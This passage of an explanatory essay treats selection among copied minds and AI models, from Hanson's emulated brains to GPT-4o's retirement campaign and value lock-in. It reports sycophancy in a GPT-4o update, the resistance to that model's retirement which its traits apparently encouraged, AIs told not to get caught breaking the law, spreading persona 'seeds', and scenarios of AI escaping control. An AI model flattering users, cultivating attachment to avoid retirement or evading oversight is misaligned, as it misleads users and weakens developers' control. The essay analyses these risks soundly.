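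Caplan also asks why employers would need willing workers when they could threaten ems with pain or deletion. Hanson does not rule out slavery, but he doubts it would be common. He argues that threats work mainly for routine physical labour and do not motivate the most productive people today. He adds that wages near the cost of hardware would leave little extra profit in owning a slave. Caplan replies that free workers are a poor test of what terror can achieve because they can quit. He cites the Soviet scientists who built nuclear weapons quickly under the threat of execution.

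Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), worries that employers might control ems more subtly, by adjusting their minds to keep them concentrated, as a stimulant drug does, or by activating the parts of their brains that produce pleasure. These ems might never want to think about anything except work. Selection for willing people would then matter less, since employers could produce the willingness themselves.

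Some people would probably accept an em's life even without coercion or adjustments. Hanson expects some to see the end of a short-lived copy as similar to forgetting a party after drinking too much. The forecast requires only a few such people, because employers could copy them as often as they liked. Alexander accepts that the ems might be happy working 18 hours a day, but does not find this reassuring. If employers selected people for enjoying such a life, the ems' contentment would not be evidence that the people they displaced were wrong to refuse it.

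### Laws and owners that limit copying

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) disagree about whether governments could prevent this outcome. James Hughes, a bioethicist, proposes labour laws, redistribution and limits on em reproduction. A law might, for example, restrict working hours or reserve 30 per cent of each em's computing time for its own interests. Hughes argues that limiting copies does not wrong anyone, because people who do not yet exist have no right to be created.

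Hanson accepts that strict population control could keep wages up, but he thinks it would be very hard to enforce. If hardware costs $1 a year per em and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, an em who needs 10,000 workers must pay them $1 million a year. He could instead run 10,000 secret copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies are unlikely to report him. The authorities would have to inspect every computer capable of running an em, and other countries would have to impose similar rules.

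In this example, a badly enforced limit also favors clans whose members keep one another's secrets, so it might speed up the evolution of Shulman's loyal clans. Shulman adds that a country with strict limits could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, and then come under pressure to drop the limits.

The humans who owned the computers might choose to run fewer ems. But each owner would gain by running another profitable worker, so limiting their number would require the owners to cooperate or a single owner to control most of the hardware. The science-fiction writer David Brin suggests that owners could tax rapid reproduction, or build complex and somewhat dangerous virtual worlds in which a few carefully raised offspring did better than many quick copies. Brin's suggestion would give ems a reason to become parents, but only because the owners had changed which traits selection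 favors.

All of this assumes that brain emulation arrives before other software can do most human work. Alexander doubted that in 2016, pointing out that engineers built cars and aeroplanes without first copying muscles or birds. His doubt looks well founded now that AI models do much skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

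## AI models copied by the companies that run them

Companies already copy AI models much as employers would copy ems in Hanson's scenario. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT consist of billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets during training and then stores as a file. An operator loads the file onto computers in a data centre and runs as many copies, or instances, as customers need. Every instance starts with the same weights, and the operator can stop it as soon as demand falls.

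In September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran about 10,000 copies of its AI on the Navier–Stokes problem. The copies were agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and OpenAI announced that they had solved the problem in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and researchers had wondered for decades whether they can break down, as Conover (2026) explains in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

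Those 10,000 agents had no offspring in the sense that matters for selection. An instance does not produce the next model, and running a model does not change its weights. People at the company decide which model to train next and what to carry over from the last one, such as its design, its training data or text that it wrote. A successful run can give them a reason to make more models that are good at mathematics. But a company could run a million copies of a model and carry nothing over to its successor, so the number of copies is a poor guide to a model's long-run influence.

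Selection among AI models now favours those that are useful to developers and customers. An em could gain copies because it wants them, because it accepts them or because it is chosen for its work. For today's models, only being chosen for their work matters much. A developer keeps a model in service if enough customers want it and it is cheap enough to run. A wish to replicate would attract no customers, and a developer who noticed it would probably try to train it away. Researchers test whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, but this ability would help a model spread only if its operator lost control of the model.

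### Harmful traits that could spread with useful ones

Selection for usefulness could also favour less welcome traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. AI systems vary, because companies train different models and customers adapt them to their own purposes. They resemble their predecessors, because developers reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. And some spread more than others, because customers prefer them and competitors imitate them.

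A system can also spread by merely appearing useful or by being hard to switch off. Hendrycks imagines one AI that a company can easily deactivate and another that it has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to drop the first, even if neither has any wish to survive. He calls behaviour "selfish" when it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends.

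Hendrycks also imagines some companies telling their AIs not to break the law and others telling them not to get caught breaking it. The AIs with the looser rule have more ways to make money, so their owners gain on more scrupulous rivals. He expects this process to become very fast, with millions of AI generations in one human lifetime.

He supports the argument mainly with invented scenarios and with the history of AI, in which developers replaced programs they could inspect with more capable ones they could not. He did not measure whether any selfish trait had become more common. He did correctly warn that training on human approval could produce models that tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the answers were too flattering, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The episode confirms that such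 a trait can arise and that a developer can remove it when people notice.

### What the Price equation requires

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had argued much earlier that copying and competition are not enough for evolution to achieve much. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, starts from the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

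Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of a blunt model, which scores 4 out of 10 for flattery, and a flattering model, which scores 6. Customers like flattery, so the next month the company runs 20 per cent more copies of the flattering model and 20 per cent fewer of the blunt one. The average score rises from 5 to 5.2. The covariance between a model's score and its growth in copies is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the same as the rise in the average. If the models had scored 4.99 and 5.01, the same shift would have raised the average by only 0.002.

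Exact copies do not differ in the trait, so selection among them cannot change it. Yudkowsky made this point about tiny self-copying machines, which could multiply without evolving if their instructions were encrypted so that any copying error scrambled them completely. Likewise, if OpenAI's 10,000 agents all ran the same weights, they had no inherited differences for selection to act on. Selection could act on ems at first because employers could choose among copies of many different people.

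Yudkowsky's conditions for selection to build complex features are stricter than Lewontin's. The things that replicate must differ substantially in their traits and in how much they reproduce. The same traits must keep helping them reproduce, and their descendants must inherit those traits accurately over many generations. New individuals must keep replacing a large part of the population.

The main difference from Hendrycks is the requirement that inheritance be accurate. Hendrycks considers the condition met if each generation resembles the last to any degree. With only a slight resemblance, selection has some effect, but the effect soon stops growing. Suppose selection adds one point to a trait in every generation, but only half of the accumulated gain survives into the next. The total goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never reaches 2. If 99 per cent survives, the total can approach 100.

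AI models have also had few generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Wu calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. If each generation lasted that long, 768 generations would take about 950 years. A good model can have a much larger advantage than 3 per cent, and a company can replace its default model in a day. A single useful trait can therefore spread quickly, but selection would have much more trouble building a complicated trait.

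Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If a developer trains eight models and releases the best, the choice supplies at most three bits, since three such questions can pick out one of eight. Ten such releases supply at most 30 bits. He thinks the complex features of corporations, which take hundreds of bits to specify, come mainly from human intelligence. Bankruptcy, in his view, adds only a handful of bits. By the same reasoning, competition between finished AI models could hardly produce an elaborate strategy for spreading. The strategy would have to come from training or a designer.

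Developers can also try to set a model's values directly. Amish parents can teach their children to want large families, but they can't examine a child, undo part of the upbringing and try again, as developers roughly can with a model. Developers don't always get what they intended, though, as the flattering update showed. Training adjusts a model's weights a huge number of times, so if it rewards customers' approval, it can make the model flattering without any competition between models. Bad training could therefore produce some of the traits Hendrycks fears even if natural selection among AI models remains weak.

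A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that selection can matter without building anything complex. For example, self-copying machines might have a circuit that stops them from multiplying indefinitely. If a copying error removes the circuit from one machine, its descendants lack it too and soon outnumber all the others. This takes only one step of selection. The objection is correct, but it applies to AI only where a system can already make copies without an operator's help. If a model runs only when a company starts it, the company limits the number of copies, as the circuit does in the example.

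### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

Customers' attachment to a model can also affect how long a company keeps it available. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and one wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

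*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a study of 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent ChatGPT's users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. That would be an example of what Hendrycks described, a trait that makes people reluctant to switch a system off. There is fairly good evidence that this happened with GPT-4o, since OpenAI reversed its decision to retire the model and gave users' preference for its style as one reason. But some of the protest had little to do with GPT-4o's particular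 traits. Lai found that many users resented losing the choice of model, and they might have defended any model they were used to.

The campaign won GPT-4o only about six more months in ChatGPT. OpenAI retired it there on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates its appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Software developers can use it through OpenAI's programming interface until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

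Selection would favour the trait only if later models inherited it. Users' attachment delayed the earlier model's retirement, but OpenAI was trying to make GPT-5 less likely to cause such attachment, and presented a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as one of its improvements. A company that cared more about keeping customers might have done the opposite.

Before the February retirement, some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o to keep it without OpenAI's cooperation (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described a new proposal that OpenAI should release the model's weights (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Its author compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe, and complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to keep but too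 valuable to give away.

If OpenAI agreed, anyone with enough computing power could run exact copies for as long as they liked. The model's survival would depend on how much its admirers wanted it. They could also retrain their copies, which would introduce variation. If the most endearing versions attracted the most users, and those users retrained them further, cumulative selection for user attachment could begin.

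### Personas that users pass on

Some users have spread text that brings out a particular character in a chatbot. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, examined hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and found a common pattern. In April 2025, a user would announce that a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a distinct character. Over the following months, the user and the chatbot would produce material that helped such characters appear elsewhere.

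Some of this material consisted of "seeds", short prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Users also made "spores", collections of information that let a particular persona continue later or on another company's model. Others posted manifestos, sometimes explicitly to get them into future models' training data. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a similar persona.

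This comes closer to meeting Yudkowsky's conditions than copying whole models does, because people can copy a prompt exactly, edit it and pass on whichever version works best. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's work, argues that this pattern of text and ideas is what replicates, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming its users. Like the norms that lower fertility, such a pattern can spread without its carriers having any children.

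Lopez's cases are good evidence that users passed these prompts on, but weak evidence of selection. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common the practice was or whether some seeds displaced others. There was also little time for selection, since about 18 weeks passed between the beginning of April and the removal of GPT-4o in August, enough for 18 generations if each took a week. The phenomenon then declined noticeably, and Lopez thinks the removal was the likely reason. If so, one company's decision did more to limit the personas than any competition between them.

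*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if selection is strong, distinct types of persona should appear by late 2026, perhaps one suited to long private relationships and another to rapid spread on public forums. If the personas still look much alike by then, that would count against strong selection. The essay warns, however, that only a few generations may have passed and that developers can change the conditions by changing how they train models.

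One reader objected that comparing the personas to parasites leaves out people's reasons for spreading them. Users may have believed that a conscious being needed their help, and acted out of misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Another reader replied that the patterns that spread best will claim to be conscious whether or not they are. The two points are compatible, because if people copy a seed when they believe its plea for help, selection favours convincing pleas. Predicting which seeds will spread therefore requires understanding why people find them convincing.

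### Companies that do without people

Selection could also act on the organisations that use AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments will come under pressure to hand more of their work and decisions to AI. Human experts need years of training, while a company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing power. Employing people also means following rules on pay, safety and taxes that hardly apply to AI. Organisations that insist on human involvement would therefore fall behind.

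Suppose one company has people check every decision and grows 3 per cent a year, while a rival that starts at the same size lets AI decide and grows 8 per cent. After twenty years the rival is 2.6 times as large. The cautious company could also adopt its rival's methods, so letting AI decide could spread without any company going bankrupt.

In this argument, a way of running an organisation spreads, which does not require AIs to want copies of themselves or their traits to evolve. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, which has earned about 60 per cent of US national income for more than a century. If AI did that work, companies and governments would have less reason to meet people's needs, and people would have less power to make them do so.

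Kulveit and colleagues do not measure whether companies that keep people involved are losing ground. Their argument also depends on AI becoming better than people at almost every kind of mental work, including supervision. But the Price equation is less of an obstacle to their argument than to Hendrycks's. Managers can copy a profitable practice on purpose, so it can become widespread without hundreds of generations of accurate inheritance.

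### Hanson's hope for AI cultures

Hanson welcomes some of the competition that worries Hendrycks and Kulveit. He thinks human cultures are drifting because selection among them has become too weak. In the Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he asks whether AIs and ems (emulations of human brains) would have the same problem. These digital minds could make up for a shrinking human population if they fully replaced human workers. But they would take their first norms from human culture, and those norms could drift as ours do.

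Hanson expects selection to be much stronger among digital minds than among humans today. Unless regulation prevented it, their wages would fall to subsistence, as in his scenario of emulated human brains ("ems"), and groups with bad norms could fail as poor societies once did. A reader doubted this, since poverty and disease should be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Hanson is less sure how much digital minds' cultures would vary. Easy communication pushes everyone towards a single culture, but groups might respond differently to the arrival of digital minds.

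Today's AI models fit this picture poorly because they earn no wages and have no communities of their own that can prosper or fail. If most AIs are copies of a few companies' models, they could also have only a few cultures among them, and Hanson gives lack of variety as one cause of human cultural drift.

In another post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is somewhat more hopeful. He writes that most people oppose letting markets control more of human life but seem more willing to let markets control much of the world of AIs. Competition there might be strong enough to keep AI cultures adaptive.

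Hanson names two attitudes that could prevent this. People who love AIs too much might give them rights that protect them from market competition. People who hate or fear AIs might pass laws that tie them to human culture, and so stop more adaptive cultures from developing. He would prefer that people see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic". He also counts continued drift as a neglected cost of AI safety efforts, and warns that digital minds might eventually overthrow strict human control, with bad results for people.

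Readers of Overcoming Bias asked what these cultures would be adapted to. One pointed out that an "adaptive" culture could be one that spreads well or one whose members have many children, while an AI is adaptive under capitalism if it earns its owner enough to pay for more copies. These criteria can conflict. Rich capitalist countries have low birth rates, so a market that rewards profitable AIs won't necessarily lead people to have more children.

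Another comment, written with the help of an AI, argued that AI cultures would change the markets that select them. For example, if companion chatbots made people lonelier, demand for them would rise. The chatbots would then be better adapted by Hanson's standard, but only because they had changed what their customers needed. Hanson could answer that human cultures have always changed their surroundings too. But he hoped that competition would correct bad norms, which is less likely if those norms can create their own demand.

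Another objection was that an AI culture's most obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. One reader answered that if human cultures are failing, AI cultures may be the only way for intelligence to survive in our part of the universe. A second reader thought this was a better argument for rolling back AI, along with the norms that keep births low. They disagree about values, since someone who cares mainly about human descendants would take little comfort in even a successful AI culture.

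Another reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether drift would matter for AIs, since low fertility was the only maladaptive trend Hanson had identified. The reply was that drift causes many kinds of maladaptation, so we should expect others. Low fertility itself is hardly a danger for models that companies copy, because a company can start more instances when it needs them, whatever the model's attitude to reproduction.

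## Proposals to control or escape selection among copied minds

Companies now decide how many instances of an AI model to run. If digital minds one day paid for their own copies, as some brain emulations would in Hanson's scenario, those that copied themselves fastest could outnumber the rest, and their values might replace everyone else's. Some writers want to prevent this by controlling competition. Others argue that minds with very different values could copy themselves equally fast, so selection need not change what minds ultimately want.

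### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against trusting evolution to produce better forms of life. He describes two ways copied minds could become ever more capable while losing what people value.

In one scenario, brain emulations ("ems") start to rent skills instead of having their own. An em rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to speak for it, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Ems that prefer to do everything themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The economy might end up full of highly intelligent systems that are not conscious.

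In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them time only for dull work. Humour, friendship, games and parenting disappear because they don't make anyone more productive.

Bostrom does not predict either outcome. Modules might work together so badly that a complete, humanlike mind remains the most efficient unit. Selection might also preserve some play as a way of showing off. He doubts that play would survive this way, partly because auditors could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders today judge borrowers by their bank statements rather than their expensive watches.

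Those who lose a competition may die out, or they may keep what they have while others take everything else. Bostrom considers both outcomes disastrous, because the winners would use resources that could have supported better lives. But someone who cares only about the minds that exist would find little to regret in the second case if a billion happy minds continued to live well while a quadrillion unconscious machines filled the rest of the galaxy.

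### The case for a singleton

One possible remedy is to stop the unwanted kinds of mind from arising. Careful checking can eliminate copying errors, but minds also change as they learn and add new abilities. Bostrom adds that some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Preventing every such change might require banning all experimentation, which he thinks would also be undesirable.

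He prefers to change which minds prosper. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete, conscious minds. For example, if a bundle of modules produces $120 worth of work a month and a complete mind produces $100, a $15 tax on the bundle and a $5 subsidy for the mind would make each worth $105 to an employer. Employers would still choose modules for jobs where they produced over $20 a month more than a complete mind.

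People who value conscious minds could also pay to support them without any government policy, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. These donors might each leave the expense to others, their values might change, and the more productive minds might seize their property or persuade governments to pass unfair laws.

A country that taxed its most productive workers would also grow more slowly than its rivals. Its leaders might abandon the policy as soon as they foresaw this, well before any rival overtook them. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. According to Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), Bostrom thinks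 life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually.

Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He adds in *What is a Singleton?* that when one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake it. A singleton would have no rivals to overtake it. Competition threatens valued ways of life but also helps remove bad governments, and a singleton would end both effects.

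### Limits with gaps in them

Hanson warns that partial limits on births favour whoever can evade them. This matters even more for copied minds, because a few evaders can multiply so quickly. A law might let each of 1,000 equal-sized clans double once a year. If one clan secretly doubles every month while the other 999 double only once, it grows 4,096-fold in a year and ends up with about two-thirds of all copies.

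In his 1994 essay, Hanson recommended taxing copies instead of forbidding them. The tax would slow population growth, and the revenue could compensate people who lost their jobs. He acknowledged that governments often fail to identify the losers from a change, and that such a tax would take money from poor ems to give to relatively rich humans.

A low tax also leaves less reason to cheat than a ban does. But if every clan pays the same rate, the tax does not help any particular values survive. To do that, the government would have to favour some kinds of mind over others, as Bostrom suggests, and the disfavoured kinds would then have the most reason to hide.

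In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary. Bostrom's remedies, by contrast, are for people who want particular values to last, whether or not those values help anyone compete.

### Three conditions for choosing the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming therefore spread without anyone choosing it for humanity as a whole.

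Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. He gives no probability for any of them and finds serious arguments on both sides.

Political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, which suggests that a world government could come next. One could also emerge if a country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the others. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to 15 per cent, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15 to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the world, and nuclear weapons help poor countries resist rich ones. Even a world government that lasted a million years might exist for only a small part of the future.

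Separate powers can sometimes cooperate without a government over them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved to the next spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Countries might do something similar by jointly building "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement even if one side later wants to break it.

However, each side would have to trust the robots' software. Assadi describes a programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear disarmament verification software that looked legitimate but accepted fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. A country that used such a trick could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

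A strong defence would let a group ignore its competitors. Some of the Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, remained hunter-gatherers partly because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so that none can affect another. Nobody knows whether weapons will favour attackers or defenders before then.

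If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability must be at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

For example, chances of 50, 60 and 50 per cent give a result of 15 per cent. If the three chances were equal, each could be at most about 21 per cent for the result to fall below 1 per cent. One would therefore need to be almost 80 per cent confident of each condition, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The true figure could be higher than this minimum, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. It could be lower if there is a chance that humanity will die out first.

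The formula supports Assadi's modest conclusion that ruling out an evolutionary future requires a lot of confidence. It does not show that such a future is likely, because its result depends entirely on the three guesses.

Assadi is also cautious about trying to prevent one. If competition shapes history more than deliberate decisions do, an attempt to stop it may well fail. A world government would raise the risk of global tyranny. He cites Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would have no freer society to compare with their own. He also cites Hanson's concern that a world government might decay for lack of competition. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination between countries may be more promising.

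### How AI could keep values fixed

A singleton would still have to stop its own values from drifting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this could be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

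The institution would first record its values in more detail than a written constitution can. It could store a mind, either a brain emulation or an AI that had studied its founders' views at length, and ask it what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible.

One proposal is to keep copies of data in many places and use error correction to repair damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five.

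The institution would also need AI systems that reliably pursued its goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be possible with enough time and effort. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to understand its AI systems, because it could stop anyone else from using less reliable ones. This part of the plan therefore assumes the institution has already brought competition under control.

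Even a loyal AI might change its values as it learned about the world. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, show each the evidence in a different order and compare their conclusions. It could reset ordinary workers often and have other systems check their work. If a philosophical argument kept changing the copies' values, a very cautious institution could forbid them to consider it.

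Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it controlled most of the world's economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or escaping into space.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could store the values and defend the institution, and less sure that it could build loyal AI and prevent drift. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are assessing feasibility and do not claim that anyone will do it.

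Such an institution could prevent the kind of change the Hutterites went through, when their families shrank by more than half even though they kept their faith and most of their children stayed in the community. It could ask a stored founder about each new custom and reject whatever the founder disliked. But later generations may have good reasons to disagree with their founders. If slave owners had been able to fix their society's values in 1800, slavery might never have ended there.

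Finnveden and colleagues accept that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe. They suggest that an institution could resist every change except those that come from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but it could also allow selection to resume. If every copy of a mind had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win elections. To prevent this, the institution would have to limit copying or give some copies less than a full vote.

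Frequent resets could also harm the AI systems if they have experiences that matter morally. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. They think it may be possible to design minds that resets do not harm, but add that an unscrupulous institution might not care.

### Copying now for the sake of something later

Values could also survive competition that no one controls, according to an argument that Assadi traces to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it in 2013. Any mind that cares about the distant future has a reason to acquire resources and make copies now, whatever it wants to do with them later. For example, someone who hopes to fill a galaxy with music gains nothing by letting a rival take it first.

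Two imaginary lineages show how this would work. The replicators want as many copies of themselves as possible, and the musicians want a great deal of music in the distant future. Each lineage starts with 1,000 copies, spends everything it earns on making more, and doubles every month. After 20 months, each has about a billion copies. The musicians have made no music yet, but they are still half the population and can turn to music once no unclaimed resources are left.

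The lineages want different things, but this does not affect how fast they grow. In the Price equation, the covariance between growth and the desire for copies is zero, so selection does not make that desire more common. Copying for its own sake could be a disadvantage, since Hanson expects ems that copy too eagerly to waste money on copies that cannot find work.

The argument is much weaker for human families. A couple might have ten children to spread their ideals, but the children could reject those ideals, as many children of Mormons have. A mind that copies itself can expect much more of its effort to serve that purpose, because each copy starts with all of its values.

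### Where the tie breaks

The musicians keep their half of the population only while they grow as fast as the replicators. Any lasting slowdown, however small, would eventually make them a tiny minority if growth continued indefinitely. If remembering and protecting their purpose slowed them by 1 per cent, they would double 0.99 times a month. After 60 months they would still have about 40 per cent of the population. After 100 months the replicators would be twice as numerous, and after 1,000 months about a thousand times as numerous.

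A real race would probably end, because resources are limited. Storing a goal could also be only a tiny disadvantage, since a mind that can run an economy needs little extra memory for it. If the musicians travelled one part in a billion slower in a race across space, they would be only 10 light-years behind after 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach for both lineages, so they could not race for ever.

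Impatience would reduce the musicians' share more. If they spent a tenth of their income on concerts from the start, their numbers would grow by 90 per cent a month instead of 100, and after two years their share would have fallen from half to about 23 per cent. Patient musicians would have kept their half, so selection in this case works against impatience rather than the love of music.

But many human desires have to be satisfied soon. People want to enjoy their own lives and see their own children grow up, and happy strangers in a million years would not satisfy those desires. The argument is therefore a reason for hope mainly about values that concern the distant future.

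Some values also restrict how a lineage may grow. If the musicians refused to create workers who suffered, or to delete copies at the end of a task, less scrupulous rivals might produce more at a lower cost. Carlsmith's (2025) talk *Can Goodness Compete?* examines whether good values are inherently less competitive than "locust-like" ones, which pursue growth and power for their own sake. The example of the two lineages suggests that the answer depends on whether a value affects what a lineage does while competing or only afterwards.

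The tie would also end if values changed in only one direction. If 1 per cent of the musicians' copies became replicators in each generation and none changed back, about half of the musicians' descendants would have stopped caring about music after 69 generations. Bostrom makes the same point about minds that enjoy life for its own sake. Unless they can prevent such losses, they need to gain at least as many converts as they lose. The musicians could protect their own values without controlling anyone else by using some of the methods in *AGI and Lock-in*, such as returning to saved copies.

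They would also need a time when they could safely stop competing. If they turned their factories into concert halls while the replicators could still attack, they might lose everything, but if they kept building defences for as long as a rival existed, they might never build the concert halls. Assadi points out that this strategy works only if defence eventually becomes much easier than attack and people are willing to give up consumption until then.

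A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locust-like rivals would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter also thought serious precautions would be necessary if defenders lacked enough of an advantage in space.

Even if the musicians succeeded, they would have to live much like the replicators until the race was over. Their final values could survive selection while generations of them lived the joyless lives that Bostrom describes. Both lineages might therefore prefer to divide the available resources at the start, since each can expect only half by racing and an early agreement would avoid the losses from racing. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, because either could gain by secretly continuing to expand.
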